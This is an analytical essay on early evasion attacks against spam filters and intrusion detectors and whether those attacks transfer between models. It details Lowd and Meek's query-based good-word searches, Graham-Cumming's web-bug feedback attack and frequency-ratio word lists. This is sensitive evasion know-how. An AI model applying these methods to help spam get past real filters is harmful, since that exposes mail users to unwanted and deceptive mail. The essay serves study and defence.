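# Early evidence of attack transfer in spam filtering and network intrusion detection

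## How did early spam filters and intrusion detectors decide, and what counts as transfer?

An evasion attack alters an input so that an already trained classifier or detector mislabels it, without changing the training data. An attack transfers when it is built on or chosen for one model and succeeds against another. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), credits the first observation of transfer to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Spammers and network intruders faced the same practical problem about ten years earlier, since they usually could not see the inner workings of the systems they wanted to get past. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts work from 2004 on spam filters among the early known evasion attacks. Some experiments of that period came close to testing transfer and others did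 not, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the filters and detectors made decisions.

### Spam filters as weighted sums

A statistical spam filter first reduces a message to a set of features, most of which are words. This representation is usually called a "bag of words" because it ignores word order. The filter then computes a score and quarantines the message if the score is above a threshold.

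The naive Bayes filter was the most popular kind according to Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. It takes its score from word counts in mail that people have already sorted. For each feature Xᵢ the training data give two probabilities, one for spam and one for legitimate mail, and the score is a sum of logarithms:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit)]

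The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each of the other terms is the weight of one feature. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class of mail.

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) gives an example with 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. The word "money" occurs in 100 of the spam messages and 5 of the legitimate ones, so the odds that a message containing it is spam are 20 to 1. The word's weight is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. The absence of "money" has a weight of only about −0.1, and filters often ignore absent words for this reason. A word with the counts reversed would have a weight of −3.0, so adding it to a message that contains "money" would exactly cancel the weight of "money". A word that is more typical of legitimate mail than of spam is called a good word.

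Rare words need special treatment because a count of zero would produce an infinite weight. Cormack describes the common remedy of adding a small constant, typically 1, to both counts. A word that occurs in three legitimate messages and no spam then gets a weight of log(1/4), or about −1.4. If a second filter is trained on other people's mail, the word may not appear in that mail at all, and the same formula then gives it a weight of log(1/1), or 0. Adding the word to a spam message would then help only against the first filter.

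A maximum entropy filter, or maxent filter for short, is logistic regression on words. Its score is also a sum:

score = λ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢXᵢ

Here Xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it does not. Naive Bayes computes each weight separately from that word's own counts, whereas maxent training adjusts all the weights together until the sums fit the spam and legitimate labels as well as possible. In Cormack's example, "Viagra" and "sildenafil" tend to appear together, so naive Bayes counts some of the same evidence twice, while maxent can divide the weight between them.

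Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maxent filter on the same half-million labelled Hotmail messages, with the same features (just under 290,000). To compare the weights, they rescaled each filter so that the median caught spam scored 1 above the threshold. The most negative weight was then −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maxent filter, so one well-chosen word could lower the median caught spam's score almost two thirds of the way to the maxent threshold. The average negative weights were nearly equal, at −0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maxent. An attacker therefore needs a list of words with negative weights against either filter, but the most effective words may differ.

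Some filters did not use a plain sum. The programmer Paul Graham's filter used only the 15 most telling tokens (words or word-like strings) in each message. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) argued that a filter using every token would be easy to fool with a big chunk of random text. He also split words into finer features, so that "free" in the subject line and "free" in the body became separate tokens with separate probabilities. This increased his filter's vocabulary from about 23,000 tokens to about 187,000. A word added to the body of a spam message can therefore correspond to different features in two filters, or affect the score in only one of them.

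### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter labels as spam, and a false negative is a spam that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. Most users mind a lost letter much more than an extra advertisement, and Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, turned this preference into a rule. If blocking a legitimate message is λ times as costly as passing a spam, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ. (This λ is a cost and has nothing to do with the maxent weights above.)

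An earlier team had used λ = 999, which blocks a message only if its spam probability is above 0.999, a threshold of about 6.9 on the score's logarithmic scale. Androutsopoulos and colleagues also tried λ = 9, a threshold of about 2.2, for a system that returns blocked mail to the sender and asks them to resend it, and λ = 1, a threshold of 0. A message that scores 5 gets through at λ = 999 but is blocked at λ = 9 and λ = 1.

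Setting a filter to avoid false positives therefore makes it easier to evade, because spammers don't have to change a message's score as much. Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate at 10% for most of their tests, which is high for a filter in real use, though part of it came from users who had mislabelled their own mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to added good words. The threshold also affects transfer, because two filters with identical weights can disagree about the same message if their owners chose different thresholds.

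### Signature and anomaly detection

A network intrusion detector inspects traffic for attacks on the computers behind it. A signature detector stores patterns from attacks that analysts have already studied, such as a run of bytes found in every copy of a particular worm, and raises an alarm when a packet contains one of these patterns. It can be very accurate on those attacks, but it misses attacks that have no signature. It can also miss an old attack if the attacker re-encodes the bytes so that the pattern disappears.

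Hand-written spam rules work in a similar way. Cormack describes a rule in SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, that looks for the word "million" followed closely by "United States dollars" or "USD". SpamAssassin gives each rule a score, adds up the scores of the rules that match, and typically labels the message as spam when the total exceeds 5.

An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever deviates too far from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. During training it builds a normal profile from statistics of ordinary packets, such as the average frequency of each byte value and how much that frequency varies from packet to packet. When a new packet arrives, the detector measures how far the packet's statistics are from the profile and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. PAYL, a 2004 detector used in the best-known evasion experiments,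 compares byte frequencies in this way.

An anomaly detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also raises alarms on harmless but unusual traffic. Because most traffic is harmless, even a low false positive rate can overwhelm operators with false alarms. NIST names the need for very low rates of both false positives and false negatives as a specific difficulty of using machine learning for anomaly detection.

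When a spam filter sums word weights, each good word a spammer adds moves the score further in the spammer's favour. An attacker trying to match a normal traffic profile can pad a packet too much, because excess copies of a common byte make that byte abnormally frequent and increase the packet's distance from the profile again. The attacker has to get the byte proportions right, which requires an estimate of the profile. Someone who can capture normal traffic on the network can compute this estimate, called an artificial profile.

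### What counts as transfer

The target is the filter or detector the attacker wants to get past. A surrogate is a model or profile, such as an artificial profile, that the attacker builds to stand in for the target. A query is an input the attacker sends to the target to see how the target labels it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target's parameters but can sometimes see its outputs.

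Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, gave transfer a formal measure. Take a model f and a second model f′. For each input x in a set X, compute a change δₓ that makes f mislabel x. Then count the inputs whose label from f′ changes as well:

Ω(f, f′) = number of x in X for which f′(x) ≠ f′(x + δₓ)

Under this definition, an older experiment shows transfer only if someone worked out the change against f and that change flips the label f′ assigns. If the second filter would have delivered a spam without the change, its delivery is not evidence of transfer.

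The two models can differ in their training data, learning method or features. Papernot and colleagues measured the effects of training data and learning method on images of handwritten digits. When they trained five logistic regression models on separate batches of 10,000 images, more than 94% of the adversarial examples made for one model were also misclassified by another. Results varied more across learning methods. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples made for a logistic regression model, while a neural network misclassified at most 38.27% of the examples from any source. All these models received the same pixels, so the experiment did not test differences in features, which can be large between spam filters. Lowd and Meek's two filters shared both training data and features, so comparing them isolates the effect of the learning method.

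Some attacks should transfer between classifiers that use weighted sums, because models trained on similar data can learn similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* shows two logistic regression models that were trained on different subsets of the same digits and ended up with similar weights, and so similar weaknesses. Spam filters should also learn similar weights for words that are common in everyone's mail, since any large sample will give "money" a positive weight. The argument is weaker for rare words and for filters trained on one person's mail. Graham hoped that these personal filters would all differ, so that a spammer could no longer rely on tweaking a message until it passed a copy of a filter on his own computer.

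Three kinds of experiment are easy to confuse, because in all of them the attacker may know almost nothing about the target's internals.

**(a) One attack, several targets.** The experimenter chooses an attack without consulting any filter and tries it on more than one. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu padded a spam with common English words and ran it through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, with very different results. If such an attack succeeds against every target, the targets share a weakness. But the experiment has no model f for the attacker to study, so it doesn't measure how much studying one filter helps against another. I would call this evidence about shared weaknesses, and about transfer only in a loose sense.

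**(b) From a surrogate to the target.** The attacker builds the attack on a surrogate and then uses it on the real system. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* lists two ways to get a surrogate: train a model on one's own data, or send inputs to the target and train a model to mimic its answers. Spammers had an even easier way, since they could install common filters such as SpamAssassin and test their messages against them, which Cormack reports they routinely did. But if the installed copy has the same rules, scores and threshold as the target, any message that passes one will pass the other. The experiment is informative about transfer when the surrogate and target differ, and more so when the experimenter knows how they differ.

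**(c) From one target to another.** The attacker queries one target until an attack gets through, then replays that attack on a different target. Lowd and Meek did only the querying. In what they called active attacks, the spammer sends test messages to a filter and learns good words from its responses (a passive attack gets no such feedback). They then measured each word list on the same filter that had supplied it, so they tested black-box evasion but not transfer.

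### A two-filter example

The following numbers are invented. Two filters, A and B, both have a threshold of 0, and a spammer adds two words to a message that both would block.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Original spam | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| First added word | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Second added word | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Total | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| Outcome | passes | blocked |

The attack works on A and fails on B, even though the first word helped on both. An experimenter who measured the weights of individual words could correctly report that a good word for A was also good for B, while one who counted delivered messages would correctly report that the attack did not transfer. The finding therefore depends on which quantity the experiment measured.

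Different kinds of experiment could have produced this table. If the spammer took the two words from a newspaper, the table shows one attack on several targets. If A was a filter on the spammer's own computer, A was a surrogate. If A belonged to a mail provider whose responses the spammer had studied with test messages, the table records a failed replay.

The outcome also depends on the threshold. Suppose B's owner raises it to +2.0 to lose less legitimate mail. B still blocks the original spam, which scores +2.5, but the padded message now passes with a score of +1.7, although no weight has changed.

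A spammer could also get past B at its old threshold by adding more good words. Three different words, each with the same weights as the first one, would bring the message's score to −0.6 on A and −0.2 on B. Two such words would bring it to +0.6 on A, which is nearly enough, and +0.7 on B. Adding more shared good words than A requires makes the message longer but leaves a margin for differences between the filters.

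## How did attackers learn good words from a filter's responses?

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), the programmer John Graham-Cumming described two attacks he had presented at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. Both targeted POPFile, his own naive Bayes filter. In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam, and POPFile delivered only 0.04% of the modified messages.

The active attack also began with random words, but each message carried a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the message. Peters (2004) explained in *spam classification breaker*, a thread on the Python mailing list, that the spammer puts an identifying code, such as the recipient's email address, into the image's web address. When a mail program displays the message, it requests the image from the spammer's server, and the request includes the code.

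When the web bug showed that a message had arrived, Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words he had added to that message. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

### A surrogate labelled by the target

A person normally labels a filter's training data, but in this attack POPFile supplied the labels. The second filter therefore learned which words POPFile accepted, which makes it a surrogate for POPFile. Atwood's *POPFile vs. POPFile* described the attack as a contest in which an "evil" POPFile beat a good one.

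The surrogate filter is useful because a delivered message doesn't reveal which of its added words helped. Suppose a message with 20 random words gets through and only two of them lowered its score. At first, the spammer can't tell those two from the other 18. But if the two turn up again in other delivered messages while the rest do not, their counts in the surrogate rise and the spammer can pick them out.

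Learning good words this way takes a fair number of delivered messages. At the passive attack's success rate, about four of 10,000 messages would have been delivered. In his 2006 account, Graham-Cumming doesn't report how many messages arrived during the active attack or how often the final word list succeeded, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can work than of how reliably it works.

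The labels were also imperfect. Wittel and Wu pointed out that a request for the image shows only that something accessed the message. The filter may still have marked it as spam, for instance if the user was looking through a spam folder. A delivered message that nobody opens produces the opposite error, because the spammer can't distinguish it from a blocked one.

The words that the attack found included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Neither is obviously connected with legitimate mail in general, and another member of the mailing list found it strange that they helped. Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. He wrote that "Berkshire" was a good word for Graham-Cumming but not for Peters himself.

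Someone else on the list suggested that 10,000 test messages were unnecessary because a spammer could collect words from the victim's public writing. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this method. About 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address online were "pure ham" to his filter ("ham" is legitimate mail). He called the method practical but less effective than the attack with feedback.

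### Blocking the feedback

Graham-Cumming wrote in 2006 that withholding all feedback from the spammer, including non-delivery reports and error messages from the mail server, defeats an active attack "trivially". For example, if the mail program does not load remote images, the web bug never sends its request and the spammer does not learn which messages got through. Mail programs were already starting to block remote images. Atwood noted that Outlook Express, in the second service pack for Windows XP, blocked images from senders who were not in the user's address book.

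Blocking remote images works best for a personal filter, where only the victim's inbox reveals the filter's decisions. If thousands of people share one filter, the spammer can get feedback more easily by opening an account behind it, sending test messages there and seeing which ones reach the inbox. Blocking images doesn't prevent this. Wittel and Wu judged Graham-Cumming's attack too laborious for a single victim but possibly worthwhile against a large group with one filter configuration. The same effort then lets the spammer reach everyone in the group.

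### Finding two messages on either side of the boundary

Lowd and Meek assumed a shared filter of this kind in their 2005 active attacks. Hotmail volunteers had each labelled too few of their own messages to train a personal filter, so the researchers pooled them. Their half-million training messages dated from before May 1, 2004. They held back 10,000 of these to tune the filters' settings, and tested on another 10,000 from the first eight days of May. The test messages had gone to users whose mail was not in the training data.

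Graham-Cumming's method depended on finding a random group of words strong enough to get an ordinary spam past the filter. The spammer learns very little from a blocked message, because the group may contain several good words and still be too weak. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by first looking for a message so close to the filter's threshold that a single word could change its label.

The FindWitness procedure needs one message that the filter accepts and one spam message that it blocks. It starts from the accepted message and removes, one at a time, the words that do not occur in the spam. If the message still passes, the procedure adds the missing words from the spam, again one at a time. The attacker submits the message to the filter after every change and stops when the filter first blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word, and the filter accepts only the earlier one.

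Suppose the filter's threshold is 0, the last accepted version scores −0.01, and "refinance" has a weight of +0.03. Adding that word raises the score to +0.02, so the filter blocks the message. The attacker cannot see these scores, but knows that they lie on opposite sides of the threshold and differ only by the weight of one word.

Sometimes that word has a very large weight, and the blocked version may then score so far above the threshold that few other words, or none, can bring it back below. Lowd and Meek found this rare when a filter has many features. An attacker who has this problem can start again from a different pair of messages or use a longer list of candidate words.

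### First-N and Best-N

In the First-N attack, the attacker sends test messages that each add one dictionary word to the blocked version. If the filter accepts a message, the added word must have a negative weight, so it goes on the list. The attack stops when the list has N words. In the invented example, adding "meeting", with a weight of −0.04, would lower the score from +0.02 to −0.02, so the word would go on the list. A word with a weight of −0.01 would leave the message blocked at +0.01, so the attacker would miss it even though it is slightly good.

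First-N collects good words in the order it finds them, so many of them may be weak. Best-N looks for the strongest. It tests the whole dictionary on the blocked version of the message to find good words, and on the accepted version to find spammy words, which cause the filter to block it. It then uses the spammy words to measure how strong the good words are.

Suppose "lottery" has a weight of +0.05. Adding it to the blocked version raises the score from +0.02 to +0.07. If the attacker then adds "meeting", the score falls to +0.03 and the filter still blocks the message. If the attacker instead adds "regards", which has a weight of −0.10, the score falls to −0.03 and the message passes. The attacker doesn't see the scores, but learns from these two results that "regards" is a stronger good word than "meeting".

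Each spammy word divides the good words into those that can outweigh it and those that can't. Suppose the attacker wants the best 100 of 5,000 good words, and 800 of them outweigh "lottery". The attacker can drop the other 4,200. If only 60 of the 800 outweigh a heavier spammy word, those 60 must belong in the top 100, and the attacker looks for the remaining 40 among the other 740. The search ends when the list is complete. It also ends if ten spammy words in a row fail to narrow the candidates, and the attacker then fills the remaining places at random from the words still under consideration.

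Lowd and Meek used a dictionary of 23,000 words, so testing every word against both versions takes about 46,000 messages before the comparisons begin.

### What the attacks cost

Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each filter, for lists of 100 to 5,000 words. The table shows how many added words were needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter, and how many queries it took to find those words.

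| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| First-N | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Best-N | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

Their best word lists compiled without queries required 112 words for naive Bayes and 149 for maxent. Feedback from a few thousand test messages therefore cut the number of words by almost half for naive Bayes and by much more for maxent. Switching from First-N to Best-N roughly halved the number again but took 16 to 20 times as many queries.

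Whether that many queries is worthwhile depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A spammer can send many of the test messages at once. Lowd and Meek also suggested restricting Best-N to words that already looked promising, which would reduce the number of queries but might miss a few of the best words.

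The 59 words for naive Bayes and the 20 for maxent come from separate attacks, and the paper reports testing each list only on the filter used to find it. These figures are therefore not evidence of type (c), transfer from one target to another.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to attack

With both filters' false positives fixed at 10%, the maxent filter let through 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. Yet attacking maxent with First-N took fewer words (20) than attacking naive Bayes with Best-N (29).

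Lowd and Meek attributed this to the maxent filter's larger extreme weights. Maxent training can give a few words a lot of influence if that improves the fit. This helps on ordinary mail, but an attacker who can search the vocabulary will find those few words and put them in every message.

First-N probably did so well against maxent because it can detect only words strong enough to carry the test message across the threshold. When a filter's weights are large, the two message versions from FindWitness may be further apart in score, so weak good words fail the test. First-N would then find fairly strong words. Without this effect, a few very large weights would not explain the result, since First-N does not try to rank words.

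To test the explanation, the researchers trained another maxent filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, reducing the variance of its Gaussian prior from 0.1 to 0.01. Every attack then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries. The Best-N attack would therefore need roughly 14 to 18 words instead of 9, still fewer than the 29 it needed against naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might help further, but it would make the filter less accurate on unaltered mail.

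### A theory of attack by queries

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied the general problem of how well an attacker can do with a limited number of queries, which they named adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The attacker knows which features the classifier uses, starts with one input labeled malicious and one labeled harmless, and can ask for the label of any other input. The aim is to find the lowest-cost input that passes, where cost is the distance from the attacker's ideal message xᵃ: a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|. Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i, so if the features are words and every aᵢ is 1, the cost is the number of words added or removed. For classifiers that use weighted sums of such present-or-absent features, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can always find a passing input at no more than twice the minimum cost, with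 a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the minimum as desired, even when some features cost more to change than others. The algorithm for present-or-absent features starts from the harmless input and keeps undoing changes to xᵃ, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the result passes. Lowd and Meek tested it on naive Bayes and maxent filters for Hotmail messages. It failed to find a starting pair in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maxent runs, but in the remaining runs it never exceeded the minimum cost by more than 50%. With the full dictionary, the median run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maxent, and produced one disguised message rather than a reusable list of good words.

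### Retraining the filter

Lowd and Meek considered several defences in their paper on good words. A filter might look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can instead paste in ordinary paragraphs from the internet that are rich in good words. A filter might also deliberately give some wrong answers to confuse an attacker who is testing it. The attacker could get around this by sending each test message several times and averaging the results, and the extra errors would also affect the filter's users.

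The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. To test it, they split their 10,000 test messages in half. In one half, they disguised each spam message by adding words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 that First-N or Best-N had found, until the message got past the filter. If 100 words were not enough, they kept the original message. They then added this half to the training data with the correct labels, retrained the filter, and tried the attack on the other half.

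Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 62.52% less spam when attacked with First-N words and 87.22% less when attacked with Best-N words. Maxent blocked 99.76% and 99.94% less, respectively. After retraining, the largest reduction was 0.15%, for maxent against Best-N words. In the other three cases, the retrained filter blocked slightly more of the disguised spam than the original filter had blocked without any attack. Retraining did not reduce the amount of undisguised spam that either filter caught.

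Once a good word has appeared in enough correctly labelled spam, the filter raises its weight and it stops being good. But the test favoured the filter. It received thousands of new messages in which the disguised spam was correctly labelled, and the researchers duplicated these messages to make them count for more, choosing the number of copies that gave the best results on test data. In practice, somebody has to notice and label the spam that got through, and the spammer can keep using the list in the meantime.

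The test also didn't let the spammer respond after the filter was retrained. A real spammer could query the retrained filter to find new good words, and the outcome would depend on whether the spammer or the filter adapted faster. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that it would be the filter, and described the study as preliminary.

A retrained filter is technically a different model from the one used to find the words, so this was the closest the paper came to replaying an attack on a second target. The attack failed, but the filter's retraining had included examples of it. Another mail provider's filter might never have received such examples, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the words would have worked there.

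## Could good words be chosen without access to the filter?

A spammer who gets no feedback has to guess which words a filter treats as good. Lowd and Meek tested three ways of guessing and measured every word list on both their naive Bayes and maxent filters. The spammer consults neither filter, so the experiment is of type (a), one attack on several targets. It is the clearest early example of that type because the two filters differed only in how they learned their weights.

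### Three ways to guess

The dictionary attack adds random dictionary words. Lowd and Meek used the dictionary from the spelling checker ispell, as they did in their active attacks.

The frequent word attack adds words that are common in ordinary English. Lowd and Meek assumed that spammers could not easily obtain other people's legitimate mail and would use public text instead. They took the 1,000 most frequent words each from news, written English and spoken English. The news text was the *Reuters-21578 Text Categorization Collection*, a set of 1987 Reuters newswire articles distributed by the UCI KDD Archive. The counts for written and spoken English came from *Word Frequencies in Written and Spoken English* (Leech, Rayson and Wilson, 2001), which used a 100-million-word sample that includes everyday conversation. A fourth list contained the 1,000 most common words in 1992 on USENET, a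 network of discussion groups, and shrank to 865 after Lowd and Meek merged variants such as "the" and "The".

The frequency ratio attack also uses spam, which anyone can collect. Lowd and Meek counted the words in a public archive's spam from April 2004, the last month of the filters' training period. They then ranked each word w by

r(w) = (frequency of w in ordinary English) / (frequency of w in spam)

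A word that is equally common in the news and in spam has a ratio of 1. A word that occurs 40 times per million words in the news and 5 times per million in spam has a ratio of 8. Lowd and Meek kept the 1,000 words with the highest ratios from each source, but only 250 from the much shorter USENET list. They left out words that never occurred in the spam, because calculating their ratios would mean dividing by zero. This may have removed some very good words, but not many, because the spam contained over 27,000 different dictionary words.

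### From word weights to word counts

In these tests, Lowd and Meek looked up the weights of the words on each list and calculated how many of those words a spammer would have to add. They did not send padded messages through the filters.

Since the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold on both rescaled filters, added words whose weights sum to −1 bring that message down to the threshold. They do the same or better for the half of the blocked spam that scored lower to begin with. If the words on a list have an average weight of w̄, the number required is

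n = −1 / w̄

An average weight of −0.005 gives n = 200 words. If the average weight is positive, n is negative, and adding the words makes the message look more like spam.

| Method | Source of words | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | ispell | −132 | −555 |
| Frequent words | Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
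| | USENET | 898 | 845 |
| Frequency ratio | Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| | Written English | 133 | 305 |
| | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| | USENET | 257 | 149 |

In describing their method, Lowd and Meek base this calculation on the average weight of the words on a list, but with the results they write that they extrapolated from the median weight. The difference can be large. In an invented list of five words, one has a weight of −0.050, one has −0.004 and three have −0.002. The average is −0.012, which gives about 83 words, while the median is −0.002, which gives 500. The average is the better guide for a spammer who draws many words from a list, because it determines their expected total weight. The ambiguity probably matters more for maxent because its extreme weights are larger.

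The counts also understate how many common words a spammer would need. The filters register only whether a word is present, so adding "and" to a spam that already contains it does nothing. For the same reason, a spammer can't make up for a short list by repeating it, and seven of the eight frequent-word counts exceed the number of words in the list they came from. Adding all 1,000 frequent Reuters words would lower a naive Bayes score by only about 0.74, even if none of them were already in the message.

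### Why random and frequent words did badly

Adding 132 random dictionary words to the median blocked spam would double its distance from the naive Bayes threshold. Lowd and Meek offered Graham-Cumming's explanation that most email was spam by then and many spam messages already contained random words, so a random word was more typical of spam than of legitimate mail.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, produced a similar effect on purpose. Their poisoning attack corrupted a filter's training data so that the filter would block legitimate mail. They added 102 randomly drawn common English words to each spam message in both the training and the test data. Without feature pruning, their naive Bayes filter's catch rate rose from 99.6% of spam to 100%, but the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from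 84.7% to 67.1%. After the filter was trained on padded spam, the added words counted as evidence of spam, even when they appeared in legitimate mail.

Frequent words did better than random ones in Lowd and Meek's test, but a spammer would usually have needed more than 1,000 of them. Because spam is also written in English, common English words tend to be common in spam and have weights close to zero. Ranking by frequency ratio moves these words down the list. For Reuters words against naive Bayes, this ranking reduced the number needed from 1,350 to 112.

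### Why public text can replace the training data

The frequency ratio is close to what a naive Bayes filter computes. Apart from smoothing, it is the inverse of the fraction inside the filter's logarithm, with public spam in place of the filter's spam and public English in place of its legitimate mail. A word with a ratio of 8 would have a weight of about −log 8, or −2.1, in a filter trained on the spammer's two collections, before any rescaling. Public text alone gives only an approximation of the real filter's weights, though Lowd and Meek pointed out that someone with the exact training data and settings could recover them exactly.

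The approximation can be useful because a large part of any English text consists of the same words. Stern and colleagues compared a list of 1,000 common words from a website for learners of English with a separately compiled collection of 2,893 emails. The emails contained 982 of the words, which made up 43% of all word occurrences. A spammer can therefore guess much of the vocabulary of other people's mail, but the overlap doesn't show which of the words are good.

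Maxent learns from the same messages, though it does not compute its weights from this ratio. If a word is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, giving it a negative weight will often improve the fit. All four frequency-ratio lists had negative weights overall in both filters, so a spammer could use any of them to lower a message's spam score in either filter.

A frequency-ratio list can also be seen as the output of a simple surrogate, a naive Bayes filter trained on public text. On that view, the naive Bayes results show what happens when the training data change, and the maxent results show what happens when the learning method changes as well. But the spammer never tests a message on this surrogate or looks for a change that would get a particular spam past it, so the experiment measures how well a general word list works, not how well individual evasions transfer.

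### The price of not knowing the filter

A spammer who doesn't know which filter will receive the message needs a list that works on both. For each source, the list must be as long as the larger of the two filters' counts: 735 words for Reuters, 305 for written English, 256 for spoken English and 257 for USENET. Spoken English needs the fewest, although USENET needs only one more and would run out at 250 words.

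A spammer who knew the target was naive Bayes would need only 112 Reuters words, and one who knew it was maxent would need 149 USENET words. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use could add 256 spoken-English words to be safe. That is about 2.3 times as many words as needed against naive Bayes (144 extra) and 1.7 times as many as needed against maxent (107 extra).

An attacker who guesses wrong would need more words. The 112 Reuters words would bring the median blocked spam only about 15% of the way to the maxent threshold, and the 149 USENET words would bring it about 58% of the way to the naive Bayes threshold.

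A spammer who doesn't know which filter is in use might need fewer words by mixing two lists. On the published figures, 75 words from the written-English list and 113 from the USENET list would have a total weight of about −1 in both filters. That is 188 words, 68 fewer than with spoken English alone. This assumes that the spammer uses no word twice and that the chosen words have the average weight of their list. Lowd and Meek did not report testing a mixture.

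All of these choices depend on hindsight. Lowd and Meek could see which source worked best because they had the filters' weights. A spammer who knew only that the target was a naive Bayes filter would not know that 1987 news stories were the best source of words. The spammer might find out by training another filter and testing the lists on it, but that filter would then be a full surrogate for the target.

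The 256 words should get at least half of each filter's blocked spam through, but the two halves could contain different messages. Lowd and Meek calculated the median separately for each filter, and a spam that naive Bayes barely blocks might score far above the maxent threshold.

### Why the best source changed with the filter

Lowd and Meek reported that the best source for naive Bayes was the worst for maxent, and vice versa, but did not explain why. In the frequency-ratio results, the order is Reuters, written English, spoken English and USENET for naive Bayes, and the reverse for maxent.

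One likely reason is that naive Bayes treats words that appear together, such as "Viagra" and "sildenafil", as separate evidence. Business news might supply words such as "dividend", "quarterly" and "shareholders", which also tend to appear in the same emails. A list full of such words would be much more effective against naive Bayes than against maxent.

Word frequency may also matter. Naive Bayes can give a strong negative weight to a word that occurs a few times in legitimate mail and never in spam. Maxent training penalises large weights, so a word that helps classify only a few messages is likely to keep a small weight. Every word on the USENET list came from the 865 most common, whereas the Reuters list could include much rarer words with high ratios.

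In the frequent-word results, the order did not reverse. USENET was the best source and written English the worst against both filters. The type of text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and ranking by frequency ratio must have contributed to the reversal. That ranking cut the number of Reuters words needed by a factor of 12 for naive Bayes but by less than 2 for maxent. For USENET words, the factors were about 3.5 for naive Bayes and 5.7 for maxent.

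These figures fit both explanations. The USENET list was also a quarter as long as the others, so the comparison between sources was uneven. A better test would use lists of equal length, match the words for how common they are in email, and compare words that often occur together against words that don't.

### Words that a stranger can guess

Paul Graham had argued in December 2002 that spammers could not find good words, something Lowd and Meek later did. Graham wrote, in a passage that Graham-Cumming quoted, that spammers would need especially innocent words, such as the names of a recipient's friends or terms from the recipient's work. These words differ for each person, and Graham thought spammers had no way to find them.

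Lowd and Meek's results show that this argument fails for a filter trained on many people's mail, because some widely used words are good enough. Lowd and Meek did not test personal filters, so their results don't refute the argument for those. They also restricted their lists to lower-case dictionary words, which excluded most of the names that Graham had in mind. Graham-Cumming's passive attack on a personal filter had almost no success, but he added random words, which also failed against Lowd and Meek's filters. His result is therefore weak evidence about how a frequency-ratio list would do against one person's filter.

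Stern and colleagues suggested a defence based on the same distinction between public and personal vocabulary. They proposed measuring how easily a stranger could guess that a word belongs to a user's vocabulary, and moving the spam probabilities of the most guessable words towards 0.5. In a filter that sums log-probability ratios, a word at 0.5 has a weight of zero when spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so adding it would not help the spammer. They designed the defence against poisoning and did not test it, but it would also make a list of good words drawn from public text less effective. The filter would lose some of the evidence in common words, and they warned that ignoring such words completely could, in extreme cases, leave only a message's headers to classify it by.

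## Did the same attack work on different spam filters and users?

Lowd and Meek's word lists worked to some degree on both of their filters, but both filters were trained on the same pooled Hotmail messages. Graham (2002) objected in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that the best good words differ for each recipient. He had in mind a filter trained on one person's own mail, which is a harder case for an attacker.

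The design of Graham's filter, which used only the 15 tokens with spam probabilities furthest from 0.5, made the objection stronger. If those probabilities are p₁ to p₁₅, the score is

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

and the filter blocked messages that scored above 0.9. Take an invented spam with 15 tokens at 0.99. Mildly good words at 0.30 are closer to 0.5 than any of these tokens, so they never enter the calculation, and a thousand of them would change nothing. Seven words at 0.005 would displace seven of the spammy tokens and bring the score down to 0.43. In a filter that adds up the evidence from every word, about 80 of the mildly good words would also get the message through. A spammer can find mildly good words in public text, but a word at 0.005 is more likely to be a colleague's name.

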